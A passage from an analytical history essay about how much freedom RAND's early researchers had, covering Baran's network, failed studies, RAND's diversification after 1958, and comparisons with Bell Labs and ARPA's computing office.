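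Prasad and Schneider write that the Pentagon finally accepted the recommendations in full. James Digby, who worked at RAND for 40 years, writes in its anniversary volume that the Air Force resisted at first and acted on the advice later, when it moved its Atlas missiles from launchers above ground to underground silos. Both accounts may be partly right, since Digby's covers the protection of missiles as well as bombers, but his shows that the study's main idea took years to win acceptance.

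In this case the researchers' freedom made a clear difference. A team that did only what the client asked could have produced an excellent list of base sites and missed the danger. But Wohlstetter's team also visited the bases and had a lot of help, including from engineers who studied how to protect aircraft. Digby thinks RAND's advice on strategy was credible mainly because it was based on many technical studies of subjects such as engines, radio and reinforced shelters.

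The study is also a poor guide to RAND as a whole. Hounshell complains that historians have treated Wohlstetter's methods and style as if they were RAND's.

### Paul Baran's network

Paul Baran's work on communications is the best evidence from the 1960s that RAND's freedom produced good research. The Air Force had asked RAND how its leaders could still send orders after a nuclear attack. Baran was already interested in the problem when he arrived in 1959. He had read the neurobiologist Warren McCulloch's work on networks of nerve cells, and wondered whether a communications network could route messages around damage as a brain might.

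The long-distance telephone system depended on a small number of switching centres. Simulations at RAND suggested that an attack would cut off most of the network by destroying these centres, even though most of the lines would survive. Collbohm had proposed using AM radio stations instead. Baran plotted the stations on RAND's computer and worked out how they could pass on a simple order to attack or not to attack. Then he talked to people at Air Force bases, learned that they needed to send far more than that, and started again with a digital network.

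Baran designed a network with no central control. A computer at each point, or node, would receive messages and pass them on. Each message would travel as separate blocks of the same size, each labelled with its origin, destination, place in the message and time spent in the network. If a node did not respond, the node before it would try another route and avoid the broken one in future. The last node would put the blocks back in order. Baran calculated that a network with about three times the minimum number of links would survive very heavy attacks with little further loss of communication, so it could be reliable even if its parts were cheap and unreliable.

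Baran presented parts of the idea to selected Air Force audiences in the summer of 1961, according to the preface to one of his 1964 reports, quoted in flyingpenguin's *1964 Introduction to Distributed Communications Networks*. Wired's claim that he sold the Defense Department on it that year is too strong. He spent the next three years answering objections, and in 1964 RAND issued his design as a series of eleven reports. In a passage from the reports, reproduced in Living Internet's *Paul Baran Invents Packet Switching*, he estimated that development would cost $23.7 million up to the end of final testing. He listed several earlier points, the first at $1.25 million, at which the sponsor could stop or change direction.

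Nobody built it at the time. AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, was the obvious contractor, but it said that the network would not work and would require rebuilding its existing system, according to Electronic Design. Baran thought that AT&T also did not want to create a competitor, although some scientists at its Bell Labs quietly supported him. The Air Force then decided to build the network itself, but the Defense Department ruled that such work belonged to the Defense Communications Agency, which had little interest in digital technology. *An Interview with Paul Baran* (O'Neill, 1990) records that Baran himself decided against going ahead in 1966. He feared that people without digital experience would build the network badly and discredit the idea.

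The British physicist Donald Davies independently invented the same method in 1965 and named it packet switching. In 1969, the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) began connecting computers through ARPANET, which grew into the internet. ARPA built the network so that researchers could share computers, not so that communications could survive a nuclear war. Invention & Technology says ARPA's engineers adopted Davies's design, while Electronic Design says Larry Roberts, who ran the project, had read about Baran's work. Baran deserves credit for inventing the method first and for the most thorough early analysis of it, but the internet would probably have used packet switching without him.

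RAND gave Baran several years to work on a problem he cared about and let him go well beyond the simple signal he began with, but it could not make anyone build what he designed.

### Studies that failed

RAND's first large systems analysis was Paxson's study of how to bomb the Soviet Union. His team compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs to find the one that would do the most damage per dollar in a single strike. They found that the best choice was a huge fleet of cheap bombers much like those of the Second World War. The Air Force's officers hated this result. Most of them were pilots who wanted RAND to recommend a far more advanced plane.

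The pilots had an interest in the outcome, but the analysis also had a serious mistake. Paxson's team ignored the fact that the United States had very little of the material needed for atomic bombs. To see why this mattered, suppose, with invented numbers, that a cheap bomber costs $1 million and has a 50% chance of reaching its target, while an advanced one costs $4 million and has a 90% chance. Per million dollars, the cheap bombers deliver 0.5 bombs and the advanced ones 0.225, so the cheap bombers look more than twice as good. But if there are only ten bombs and each plane carries one, the cheap bombers deliver five and the advanced ones nine. Paxson's team had calculated correctly for the wrong goal, which became known at RAND as the "specification problem".

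The next large study, on defending the United States against air attack, was even broader. Ed Barlow drew a flow chart of the whole problem and gave each box to an expert. The subjects included radar, fighter design, bombing tactics and anti-aircraft guns. Hounshell judges that this study failed too, because the team could not combine the parts into a workable method for planning an air war. After the study ended in 1951, RAND decided to stop such broad analyses and concentrate on smaller problems with large possible benefits. Digby remembers the study more kindly, pointing out that its teams invented early versions of weapons and radar methods that the armed forces later used.

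RAND's nuclear physicists spent much of their early effort on an atomic-powered bomber. They called one design the "Percojet" and claimed that it could evade radar and reach any target in the Soviet Union. Better calculations showed that radiation from the engine would probably kill the crew on the way. The physicists kept working on the bomber despite the growing problems until 1950, when the government's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb gave them other work.

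The Viet Cong motivation and morale studies of the 1960s did more harm to RAND's reputation. Guy Pauker helped set up the project, and Joseph Zasloff led the first field team, with John Donnell. Zasloff and Donnell found the insurgents highly dedicated, whereas Leon Gouré later claimed that bombing was breaking their morale. Gouré was wrong on the most important point, since the insurgents and their North Vietnamese allies kept fighting for another ten years and won. Not all of RAND's researchers agreed with him. INFORMS counts more than 500 RAND reports related to the war, and quotes a historian who found both supporters of American policy and advocates of withdrawal among the staff.

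Only some of these failures are evidence against giving researchers freedom. Paxson and Barlow had plenty of it and used it to attempt studies too large for their methods. But in the Vietnam case, RAND's president chose the subject and then replaced the project's leader, and the work became less accurate.

A failed study could also lead to successful ones. Paxson's bombing study needed more computing power than anyone could supply, which helped persuade RAND to build its own computer. It also raised questions that Bellman answered with dynamic programming. Hitch and his economists learned from the failures to work on smaller problems they could define properly. A funder who had cancelled everything connected with the bombing study would have lost some of RAND's best mathematics.

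### Credit that belongs elsewhere

Admirers often credit RAND with ideas that it developed but did not originate. Prasad and Schneider, for example, write that its scholars "developed the basics of game theory, linear programming, and Monte Carlo methods", though all three began elsewhere.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded the field of game theory with a 1944 book, two years before RAND began. Von Neumann then advised RAND, which became the leading centre for the subject. Researchers at Los Alamos, the atomic weapons laboratory, developed the Monte Carlo method, which estimates an answer by running a calculation many times with random numbers. INFORMS credits RAND with better ways to generate the random numbers and to get accurate answers from fewer runs.

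Linear programming finds the best value of some quantity, such as the lowest cost, when all the limits on it are linear. George Dantzig's simplex method solves such problems by moving from corner to corner of the region of allowed solutions, improving the result as it goes. Dantzig and his colleagues developed the method at the Pentagon between 1947 and 1952, when he moved to RAND, though both Invention & Technology and RAND's anniversary volume present it as RAND's. RAND's researchers then extended the method and wrote most of the early computer programs for it.

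RAND has a stronger claim to early artificial intelligence, but it shares that credit too. Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw of RAND worked with Herbert Simon, a professor at Carnegie Tech in Pittsburgh who spent several summers in Santa Monica. By 1956 they had built the Logic Theorist, a program that could prove simple theorems in mathematical logic. Researchers at MIT, IBM, Bell Labs and elsewhere were working on related problems. Newell and Simon had met through a practical project, a simulated air defence centre where RAND studied how crews worked under stress.

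RAND was also only one of the institutions behind Kenneth Arrow's work on voting. In the summer of 1948 the philosopher Olaf Helmer told Arrow he was uneasy about treating countries as players in a game, because a country has no single set of preferences. Arrow thought economists had already solved this and agreed to write an explanation. Instead, he proved that no voting method can combine individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking while meeting a few reasonable conditions. He finished the report at RAND in July 1949, and it became his doctoral thesis and part of the case for his Nobel Prize. RAND gave him the question and two summers to work on it, but he belonged to the Cowles Commission, an economics institute in Chicago, which published the work as a book.

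### Did freedom cause the successes?

RAND's researchers had advantages besides freedom. In an internal memo that Prasad and Schneider summarise, Augenstein listed outstanding people and the best computers alongside managers who left them alone. Since RAND had all of these at once, its successes cannot show how much each contributed. Bellman had tenure at Stanford before he joined, and Arrow and Nash might have done important work anywhere.

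RAND had its own computer, the Johnniac, which its engineers named after von Neumann. It began running in 1953 and was one of fewer than ten of its type. An equally able mathematician with the same freedom but no computer would have found it much harder to do what Baran and Newell did.

RAND also had new problems and secret information. Atomic weapons, long-range rockets and game theory were only a few years old, so an able researcher could find important questions that nobody had studied. Augenstein's best-known work relied on secret data suggesting that hydrogen bombs would be lighter and more powerful than experts had expected. He realised that a missile carrying one could miss by a wide margin and still destroy its target, and his 1954 report helped persuade the government to build intercontinental missiles. Few people outside the weapons programme could have written that report, however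 much freedom they had. Augenstein and Ware later said that the time and place had a lot to do with RAND's success.

RAND's work on foreign countries offers a rough way to separate the effects of money and freedom. Jonathan Pollack, an Asia specialist at RAND, writes in RAND's anniversary volume that the Air Force paid for studies of the Soviet Union with no significant guidance or oversight. RAND's researchers practically created the field. RAND also studied Latin America, the Middle East and Japan, but without comparable Air Force support it never built up enough specialists for sustained work on them. The results were far weaker, even though the institution was the same and much of its culture must have been too. Steady money was probably essential, though this comparison is not clean either, because everybody was more interested in the Soviet Union.

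Another problem is that people remember successes and forget most of the rest. Bellman wrote about 75 unclassified research memoranda and 250 papers for RAND by 1962, but most readers know him for one idea. Suppose free and directed projects each have a one in twenty chance of becoming famous. An organisation that runs 200 free projects will have about ten famous results, even if freedom makes no difference. To learn whether freedom helped, a historian would need to know how many projects of each kind RAND began and how many of each succeeded. Much of RAND's early work was secret, which makes them harder to count.

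Bellman gave a similar warning about histories of discovery. He wrote that once people know what happened, they can easily find convincing reasons why it had to happen, and that nobody should take those reasons too seriously.

Still, some of the work would almost certainly have been worse if the researchers had kept strictly to a client's question. Wohlstetter's team would only have chosen base sites, and Baran might have stopped at his radio network. In both cases the Air Force supplied an important problem, and the researchers improved the question and kept working on it. This is better evidence for letting researchers change a question than for letting them choose every subject. Of the five successes in the table below, only the prisoner's dilemma experiment began with a question the researchers found entirely on their own, and it was also the cheapest.

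| Work | Who chose the question? | Who paid? | How long did it take? | What came of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite report | LeMay | Army Air Forces | Under a month, 1946 | Accurate forecast; further satellite studies |
| Dynamic programming | Bellman, at Paxson's suggestion | Air Force, through RAND | About eight years, 1949–57 | A standard method in operations research and control theory |
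| Prisoner's dilemma | Flood and Dresher | Air Force, through RAND | 100 rounds in 1950; published in 1958 | A standard model in several sciences; little military use |
| Bomber bases | Air Force; Wohlstetter's team changed the question | Air Force | About three years, 1951–54 | A new emphasis on surviving a first strike |
| Baran's network | Air Force; Baran widened the question | Air Force | About four years, 1960–64 | Not built; an early design for packet switching |
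| Paxson's bombing analysis | RAND | Air Force | Finished soon after the Soviet atomic test of 1949 | Rejected; led to better mathematics and computing |
| Air Defense Study | RAND | Air Force | About two years, 1949–51 | No workable overall method; some useful inventions |
| Nuclear-powered bomber | Unclear; the physicists persisted with it | Mainly the Air Force | Several years, to about 1950 | Abandoned |
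| Viet Cong morale studies | Collbohm and the sponsor; Pauker chose the first topic from a list | Defense Department | Several years, from 1964 | Sound early findings, then misleading claims about bombing |

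## Why did RAND's researchers lose much of their freedom?

RAND's researchers lost much of their freedom in stages between 1958 and 1972. The Air Force became a more difficult client and paid for a smaller share of the work, while other clients wanted answers to their own questions. In 1966 RAND's trustees decided to move into domestic policy, where politicians and the public took much more notice of what researchers wrote.

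### The surrender debate of 1958

In August 1958 Thomas Phillips, a retired brigadier general, wrote in the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* that three non-profit agencies were studying whether the United States could keep fighting after an all-out nuclear attack. He added that one of them was studying when it would be better to surrender. He also mentioned *Strategic Surrender*, a new book by Paul Kecskemeti of RAND's social science division.

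Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former Secretary of the Air Force, had the article printed in the Congressional Record. According to American Diplomacy's *The Better Dead Than Red Amendment* (2004), Symington cared little about surrender studies and wanted to show that President Eisenhower had neglected the country's defences. But Senator Richard Russell of Georgia took the subject very seriously and proposed an amendment to a spending bill that would forbid the government to pay anyone to study "when and how or in what circumstances" the United States should surrender. Officials who commissioned such a study would lose their salaries.

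Several senators thought the amendment unnecessary but feared that a vote against it would look like a vote for surrender. Lyndon Johnson, the majority leader, tried overnight to talk his friend Russell out of it but failed. The Senate passed it 88 to 2, and Time magazine called surrender "the year's silliest issue".

Kecskemeti's book was mostly a history of how wars had ended since the First World War, not a plan for anyone's surrender. He had started it under President Truman and worked on it part time. That November, Phillips explained in *More About Strategic Surrender*, a letter to an Air Force magazine, that he had meant a study by another agency, which he still did not name. He had called RAND's book only "a straw in the wind", but its title led many readers to assume that it was the surrender study, so RAND was blamed for another agency's work. The magazine's editors had earlier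 denied that any such study existed, but now accepted that it did.

Prasad and Schneider argue that the affair made RAND more cautious, because its managers had to consider how politicians might misuse a study. This is plausible, but the effect can't have been very strong at first. In 1960 Herman Kahn published *On Thermonuclear War*, which argued that the United States could survive a nuclear war and in some sense win it. It was not an official RAND book, but parts of it had already appeared as RAND papers, and it was far more provocative than anything Kecskemeti had written.

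### Trouble with the Air Force

RAND also had a problem with money, because the Air Force's budget shrank between 1955 and 1960, both in absolute terms and relative to the rest of the defence budget. In the same period, RAND gave the Air Force unwelcome advice. It reported favourably on the Navy's Polaris missile, and a 1959 RAND study questioned the value of the B-70, a very fast bomber that the Air Force hoped to build. *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, a RAND memorandum, even listed extensions of the Polaris idea among the options that RAND was investigating for the mid-1960s.

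The Air Force froze RAND's budget in 1959. Prasad and Schneider write that it did so "presumably" because of both the budget cuts and the disputes. The cuts alone could explain the freeze, and RAND had annoyed the Air Force before without losing money. Its first bombing study infuriated the pilots, and its study of bomber bases angered General LeMay, but the Air Force kept funding RAND for years after both studies.

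RAND looked for other clients, which came to include the Atomic Energy Commission, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and several offices in the Defense Department. One of these was the office of the Secretary of Defense, and Hounshell thinks historians have overlooked how much working for it harmed RAND's relations with the Air Force.

Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, brought RAND researchers into the Pentagon to introduce planning and budgeting methods that RAND's economists had developed for the Air Force. The Air Force had rejected these methods, but now its superiors imposed them. McNamara's office also paid for more and more research at RAND, which often conflicted with the Air Force's views. The Air Force had put up with RAND's independent advice as its main customer, but was less happy once its superiors could use that advice against it. It began building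 its own ability to do systems analysis, largely without RAND.

Meanwhile, Congress was pressing the Air Force to spend less on outside consultants. By December 1961 the non-profit research organisations needed defending in public, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Nonprofits’* (1961) called them "a unique and justifiable solution" to the demands of the time. Eugene Zuckert, the Secretary of the Air Force, tried to tighten control over RAND and left the negotiations to his deputy, Max Golden.

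Golden reported on 28 April 1962 that he had listened to Collbohm for more than an hour and then told him that the Air Force, unlike RAND, did not have "the callous luxury of jeopardizing the national interest". But Collbohm's threat to close RAND worked, and Golden agreed to renew the old terms. Hounshell believes that Zuckert was sincerely trying to do what Congress wanted, so the dispute is not good evidence that the Air Force wanted to punish RAND for its conclusions.

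Some of RAND's habits changed even though it kept its old contract. Frank Stanton, who chaired RAND's board in the 1960s, says in an oral history at Columbia University that by his time RAND generally discussed its ideas for studies with the Air Force, so that the Air Force knew what it was paying for. Stanton wanted a fund, something like an endowment, for studies that the Air Force did not want. Discussing a study with a client is not the same as asking permission for it, but it may make a researcher quicker to drop an awkward idea.

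### The move into domestic policy

In 1965 President Johnson required nearly all federal agencies to adopt McNamara's budgeting system. By then, RAND's former researchers worked throughout the government, and civilian officials began to want RAND to do for them what it did for the military. That year Henry Loomis, the deputy commissioner of education, asked RAND to study methods of teaching. Collbohm declined because he wanted RAND to stick to military work.

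The trustees disagreed with Collbohm. They voted on 14 July 1966 to end RAND's exclusively military focus, according to a grant summary on Grantome, a database of research grants. Time's 1966 report that he would leave at the end of the year made his departure look like an ordinary retirement, but Prasad and Schneider write that the board pushed him out.

His successor was Henry Rowen, a 41-year-old economist who had started his career at RAND. He had spent the previous five and a half years in Washington, first at the Pentagon and then at the Bureau of the Budget. Rowen told Time that public policy badly needed better analysis and that RAND could supply it. In 1968 he and New York's mayor, John Lindsay, set up the New York City-RAND Institute to bring McNamara's style of management to the city's agencies. By 1972, Rowen's last year as president, almost half of RAND's projects were in social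 science.

RAND's work on the New York police drew it into city politics. Mayor Lindsay had asked for help with the police department after scandals over drugs, corruption and brutality. RAND's researchers studied cases in which an officer had been accused of a crime or of abusing a citizen, and found that the officer received anything worse than a reprimand in fewer than 5% of them. Somebody leaked the findings to the *New York Times*, and many police officers concluded that RAND was working for the mayor against them. RAND retracted its proposals under pressure from the police unions.

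RAND's researchers had offended powerful people before. But LeMay argued against the study of bomber bases mostly in private, and Albert Wohlstetter could take his case to a higher official. The police unions could fight in public, and the mayor had to win elections. Secrecy had restricted what RAND's researchers could publish in the 1950s, but it had also protected them from public pressure.

RAND's subjects changed along with its clients. Prasad and Schneider write that its output in applied mathematics fell to very little from the 1970s and stopped in the 1990s, and that physics, chemistry and astronomy declined in the same way. RAND also gave up departments based on academic disciplines and, INFORMS notes, now organises its research in units for areas of policy. A mathematician in a health or education policy unit has more reason to work on the client's problem than one in a mathematics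 department, where colleagues will value a good theorem.

### Augier, March and Marshall on why originality fades

*The Flaring of Intellectual Outliers* (Augier, March and Marshall, 2015) gives the most developed explanation of RAND's decline. The paper studies small groups of thinkers who greatly influence ideas for a short time and then lose that influence. Its only case is RAND, whose most creative period it dates to about a decade from the late 1940s.

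Augier and colleagues drew on archives, interviews, Smith's 1966 book and Digby's collection of recollections. The documents they list include a memo called "Trends at RAND", which the political scientist Charles Lindblom sent to Charles Hitch in December 1959, and a talk that the sociologist Herbert Goldhamer gave to RAND's managers in 1972. Two of the three had worked for RAND. Andrew Marshall joined in 1949, according to a note to another article by him and Augier, and James March was a consultant there from 1965 to 1969. They knew RAND well, but like the people they interviewed, they may have been inclined to think well of its early years.

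Augier and colleagues identify five conditions behind RAND's originality.

- **A belief in fundamental research.** RAND's leaders expected practical ideas to come from basic work, so they did not demand a use for everything in advance.
- **Optimistic urgency.** The researchers thought that their problems were extremely important and that they could solve them.
- **Renegade ambition.** RAND looked for ambitious people who were willing to challenge accepted views.
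- **Intellectual cronies.** Researchers recommended friends and former colleagues whom they knew to be exceptionally clever and imaginative. RAND often hired them, and they trusted one another from the start.
- **Combinations of variety.** RAND mixed people from different disciplines and encouraged them to work together, although most people prefer the company of those like themselves.

The last two conditions tend to conflict, because people who hire their friends usually end up with colleagues who resemble them. RAND seems to have avoided this because the friends came from many fields, but a funder who copied only the informal hiring might get a clique. Like Augenstein's list of RAND's advantages, the study can't show which of the five conditions were necessary.

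The authors argue that success destroyed these conditions. A successful organisation becomes sure of itself, survives and grows, which is good for it in most respects but reduces variety. According to Lee (2015), March told Stanford's business school that very confident people pay little attention to evidence that they are wrong. They repeat what worked before and try fewer new things.

Growth also reduced researchers' freedom. RAND grew from 225 employees and a budget of $3.5 million in 1948 to 1,100 employees and more than $20 million in 1962. Researchers could no longer know most of their colleagues, so they stayed with familiar people and ideas. RAND added administrators, committees and meetings. According to Lee, it also began to hire people who cared more about pay and careers than about research, which made it less attractive to those who cared most about research.

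Augier and colleagues propose several remedies. An organisation can encourage people to look further ahead, because exploratory work usually takes a long time to produce results. It can protect such work from demands for efficiency. It can appeal to researchers' professional identity, so that they explore because that is what scientists do, without calculating the benefits. More surprisingly, it can give people false information about how likely exploration is to succeed.

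The argument for giving researchers false information is that most new ideas fail, so people who know the true odds may explore less than the organisation needs. Suppose an idea has a 2% chance of success and would be worth 100 times its cost if it succeeded. It is worth trying for the organisation, since the expected return is twice the cost, but a researcher with one career might sensibly refuse. Lying to researchers about the odds would be a poor solution because they would eventually notice. A funder could get the same result honestly by continuing to pay people whose ideas fail.

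The theory convincingly explains why originality tends to fade, but it explains RAND's loss of freedom less well, because researchers can have either without the other. The theory also focuses on slow changes inside RAND, while several of the decisions that limited its researchers came from the Air Force, Congress and RAND's own board.

### Four explanations and the dates

The Air Force probably did lose patience with RAND, but more because RAND worked for the Air Force's superiors than because it criticised the Air Force. A common explanation is that the Air Force grew tired of independent advice. The B-70 study and the budget freeze came in the same year, and the Air Force's own work in systems analysis followed RAND's work for McNamara. But the Air Force kept funding RAND. If it still provided about 68% of RAND's money in 1962, as it had in 1959, it spent at least $13 million a year, up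 from a little over $3 million in 1948. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different years, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Nonprofits’* put RAND's defence contracts at about $15 million a year in the same period. The Air Force's share fell mainly because other clients' spending rose even faster.

Prasad and Schneider put most weight on another explanation, the demands of having many clients. Each client had its own rules and standards, each new contract took work to arrange, and RAND had to replace its flexible staffing with a formal system. Something similar had happened on a small scale after 1950, when the Atomic Energy Commission became the main funder of RAND's nuclear physicists and the Commission's security rules isolated them.

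The dates are also a problem for this explanation, because much of the fall in the Air Force's share came before 1960, so RAND acquired many of its new clients during the years that its admirers praise. Having several clients can also make researchers safer, because no single client can threaten to close the organisation. The kind of contract probably mattered more than the number of clients. The Ford Foundation's money, for example, gave RAND more freedom because it didn't require researchers to answer a client's question, whereas an agency that paid for a study of teaching methods would expect them to keep to that subject.

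Growth and administration can't explain the timing well. RAND's staff growth averaged about 12% a year between 1948 and 1962, a period that includes all of its best years. Growth had almost stopped before the trustees changed RAND's direction, with staff rising only from 1,100 to nearly 1,200 by 1966. RAND's managers could also make it smaller when they wanted to. In the 1950s they turned its training simulations for air defence crews into a separate company, the System Development Corporation, because the work had become large and routine. Growth may still have mattered if trouble began only above a certain size, but nobody has shown what that size was.

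RAND may also simply have lost its first generation and run out of new problems. Many important people left at about the same time. Ed Barlow left in 1960, and in 1961 Hitch went to the Pentagon and Allen Newell moved to Carnegie Tech full time. Nathan Leites, whose study of the Soviet leadership had inspired many colleagues, left for the University of Chicago in 1962. Others had already gone to NASA or the Advanced Research Projects Agency after the Soviet Union launched its first satellites in 1957.

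However, Barlow left because he was not free enough, so his departure was a result of the lost freedom, not a cause of it. Richard Bellman stayed until 1965, and Paul Baran did his best-known work between 1960 and 1964, so RAND still had talent and good problems. But other organisations took over the problems in missiles and space. The Air Force built up its own research staff and hired the Ramo-Wooldridge Corporation to manage its intercontinental missile programme, and the government gave much of the work on space to NASA.

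Changes in RAND's clients and contracts best explain why its researchers lost freedom. In the early 1950s one client, the Air Force, had plenty of money, depended heavily on RAND and asked for little in advance. By the mid-1960s the Air Force had other sources of advice, and most of the new clients had no reason to be so generous. Growth and the departure of the first generation better explain why the work became less original. The decision of 1966 was still not inevitable, because Collbohm wanted to refuse the new work and the trustees could have supported him. RAND might then have been smaller and freer, or it might have depended completely on an Air Force that needed it less.

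### Was diversification a mistake?

Prasad and Schneider think RAND lost its edge when it diversified, though they accept that it remains impressive. There is a good case that the trustees were right to diversify, because the Defense Department's spending on basic research fell through the 1960s and the old arrangement might not have lasted anyway.

Diversification also made RAND less dependent on the military budget. Hounshell reports that spending on domestic research caught up with spending on national security research in the late 1970s. National security rose again to about 80% of RAND's budget during President Reagan's military expansion in the 1980s, and after the Cold War the two moved back towards equal shares. RAND would have had much more trouble in the 1970s and 1990s if it had done only military research.

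Some of the domestic work was excellent. The best-known example is the Health Insurance Experiment, which RAND ran for the federal government in the 1970s and early 1980s. RAND randomly assigned families to insurance plans that covered different shares of their medical bills. Families with free care used considerably more of it, but on average they were hardly any healthier, although some poor people with health problems did benefit. RAND exaggerates when it claims to have "invented health insurance as we know it", since millions of Americans had health insurance long before the experiment. But the experiment still provides some of the best evidence on how much medical care people use when they have to pay for it, and it took years of steady funding from a civilian client.

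RAND's later work looks worse when judged by its new mathematics or computing, but better when judged by its useful evidence about public policy. The two kinds of research also need different amounts of freedom. A mathematician can change the question at any time, but the researchers on the health experiment had to follow a fixed design for years to get a reliable answer.

Another criticism is that early RAND had too little public accountability. Taxpayers paid for research they often could not read, on questions they had no say in. Coyne and Bills complain that admirers of early RAND overlook the drawbacks of such research. Hounshell cites the historian James Fleck, who finds that the Air Force and the Advanced Research Projects Agency supplied 75% of the money for artificial intelligence research between 1954 and 1964. Because these agencies could avoid the usual peer review, they built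 up a few strong centres, including RAND and Carnegie Tech. Without that review, few outsiders could object if the agencies chose badly.

RAND's people also had political influence. Hounshell writes that they helped shape John F. Kennedy's defence policy in the 1960 election, including his "trumped-up" claim that the United States was behind in missiles. Before Rowen left the Bureau of the Budget to become RAND's president, he thought he had secured for RAND the job of running the Urban Institute, a new research centre modelled on it. Joseph Califano, President Johnson's chief adviser on domestic policy, prevented this. As a government official, Rowen had tried to give a valuable role to the organisation he was about to lead. RAND had left Douglas Aircraft to escape this sort of conflict of interest.

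RAND's independence was a check on the government, as its defenders can argue, but it mainly made the Air Force and the intelligence agencies answerable to other officials. RAND's work on Polaris and the B-70 gave officials a second opinion on the Air Force's claims, and its studies of the Soviet economy gave them one on the Central Intelligence Agency's estimates. Stanton recalled in another part of his oral history at Columbia University (2006) that the Air Force's leaders regularly met RAND's board and that some of the Air Force's most promising officers lived and worked in Santa Monica. He thought RAND's advice would have had no effect without this access. Few people outside the government had similar access.

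Attempts to make RAND more accountable did not always improve its research. The Senate banned a kind of study that RAND had not done, and the New York police unions forced RAND to withdraw its proposals. Publishing the results and letting outsiders criticise them would have been a better remedy than giving outsiders a veto over the questions. RAND already did this with much of its unclassified work in the 1950s, but it would have needed the Air Force's consent to do the same with its secret work.

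## What happened at other bodies that gave researchers a free hand?

Other bodies also let good researchers choose much of their own work. Bell Labs, funded by a telephone company, had done so since before the war. Later, the Defense Department's ARPA, the oil company BP, a private institute in Santa Fe and a small Pentagon office each tried something similar. These bodies differed so much in size and funding that comparing them helps to separate RAND's own bad luck from problems any such body is likely to face.

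### Bell Labs and the telephone monopoly

AT&T and its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, set up Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1925. AT&T ran most of the American telephone system, and regulators let it charge enough to cover its costs and earn a fair return. Its local companies passed a small percentage of their revenue to the parent, which spent some of it on research, so nearly everyone with a telephone helped fund Bell Labs. No rival could undercut AT&T by skipping the research. AT&T could also wait for results, because it expected to own its network for decades and could use an advance in electronics, materials or mathematics somewhere in it.

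Only a small part of Bell Labs resembled RAND. In the late 1960s, Bell Labs employed about 15,000 people, some 1,200 of them with doctorates. Most of the staff designed and tested telephone equipment, and perhaps a tenth worked in research. The researchers' managers, who were mostly scientists themselves, judged them each year on the work they had done rather than on proposals for future work.

At Bell Labs, a manager chose the problem that led to the transistor, the lab's most famous invention. Mervin Kelly wanted an electronic replacement for the telephone system's mechanical switches and fragile vacuum tubes, and in 1945 he set up a group to study the physics of solids. William Shockley, one of its leaders, designed an amplifier that did not work. John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface of the material were preventing it from working, so he and Walter Brattain put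 the amplifier aside and studied surfaces. They built the first transistor in December 1947. As with RAND's study of bomber bases, someone else supplied an important problem and the researchers were free to change their approach to it.

No manager at Bell Labs assigned Claude Shannon his mathematical theory of communication, which he published in 1948 after working on it on and off for about eight years. But researchers who could choose their own subjects did not always get the equipment they needed. When Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie wanted to write a new operating system in 1969, Bell Labs had just pulled out of an expensive operating system project, and managers refused to buy them a large computer. Thompson wrote the first version of Unix on a small machine that few people were using. The group got a better machine by promising a system for preparing documents, which the patent department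 then adopted.

The Justice Department sued AT&T as a monopoly in 1974, and in 1982 the company agreed to give up its local telephone companies. The break-up took effect on 1 January 1984. AT&T kept most of Bell Labs but could no longer fund it by charging local subscribers, and the company had to compete for long-distance customers.

Good research continued for at least another decade. In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, showed how a quantum computer could break widely used codes, and a group of physicists there built a new type of laser. In 1996 AT&T moved most of the laboratories into Lucent, an equipment maker that ran into severe trouble a few years later. In 2002 an outside committee found that Jan Hendrik Schön, one of Bell Labs' most admired young physicists, had committed misconduct in at least 16 of the 24 cases it examined. His managers and colleagues had not stopped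 him, which is a warning about relying on informal review. Lucent's successor withdrew from basic physics in 2008.

The break-up removed the money that had let Bell Labs wait years for results, but it doesn't follow that the government should have kept the monopoly. Subscribers had never agreed to pay for physics research, and competition made long-distance calls much cheaper.

### ARPA's computing office

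ARPA began in 1958, after the first Soviet satellites. In October 1962 J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist, took charge of what became its Information Processing Techniques Office. Most computer users then handed over a stack of punched cards and came back later for the result. Licklider wanted people to work with a computer directly and get answers at once. He had roughly $10 million a year, a large sum for computer science at the time, and he gave much of it to a few leaders who already shared his aim. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) received $2.2 million in 1963. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon in Pittsburgh and John McCarthy at Stanford also got substantial support.

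The office's director could make these grants without a panel of reviewers. He visited the laboratories, and once a year their leaders met to present their work and criticise one another's. Licklider left in 1964 and was succeeded by Ivan Sutherland, a 26-year-old computer scientist. Directors usually came from research and returned to it after a few years. These short terms limited the damage one person's bad judgement could do, although successive directors tended to come from the same circle.

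The researchers chose most of their own questions, but the directors could also insist on some projects. In 1966 Robert Taylor, Sutherland's successor, asked ARPA's head for money to connect the laboratories' computers. By his own account, he got $1 million after about twenty minutes. Several of the leaders he supported did not want to join because they expected strangers to use up their computing time. Taylor and Larry Roberts, who ran the project, pressed them until they did. ARPANET, the office's best-known product, was therefore due in good part to direction. The office also paid for much early work on shared computers, graphics and artificial intelligence, where researchers had a freer hand.

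In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from paying for research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function". A year later Congress loosened the wording to allow research that the Secretary of Defense thought had a potential military relationship. ARPA's managers still asked for military justifications. George Heilmeier, who became the agency's director in 1975, made each programme explain what it was trying to do, what was new about it, what it would cost and how to tell whether it had worked. Licklider, who had returned to run the computing office in 1974, found these demands hard to meet and left in 1975.

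ARPA kept funding researchers after it stopped giving them a free hand. From 1983 the agency, by then called DARPA, spent about $1 billion over a decade on its Strategic Computing programme, which aimed at particular military products such as a self-driving vehicle. Some of the earlier freedom continued at Xerox's new research centre in Palo Alto, which Taylor joined in 1970. He hired many people whom ARPA had supported, and they built one of the first personal computers.

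Heilmeier's questions were reasonable for a public agency to ask, but they are much easier to answer for a vehicle than for an idea as broad as Licklider's. An office that has to answer them every year will therefore probably fund more vehicles.

### BP's Venture Research

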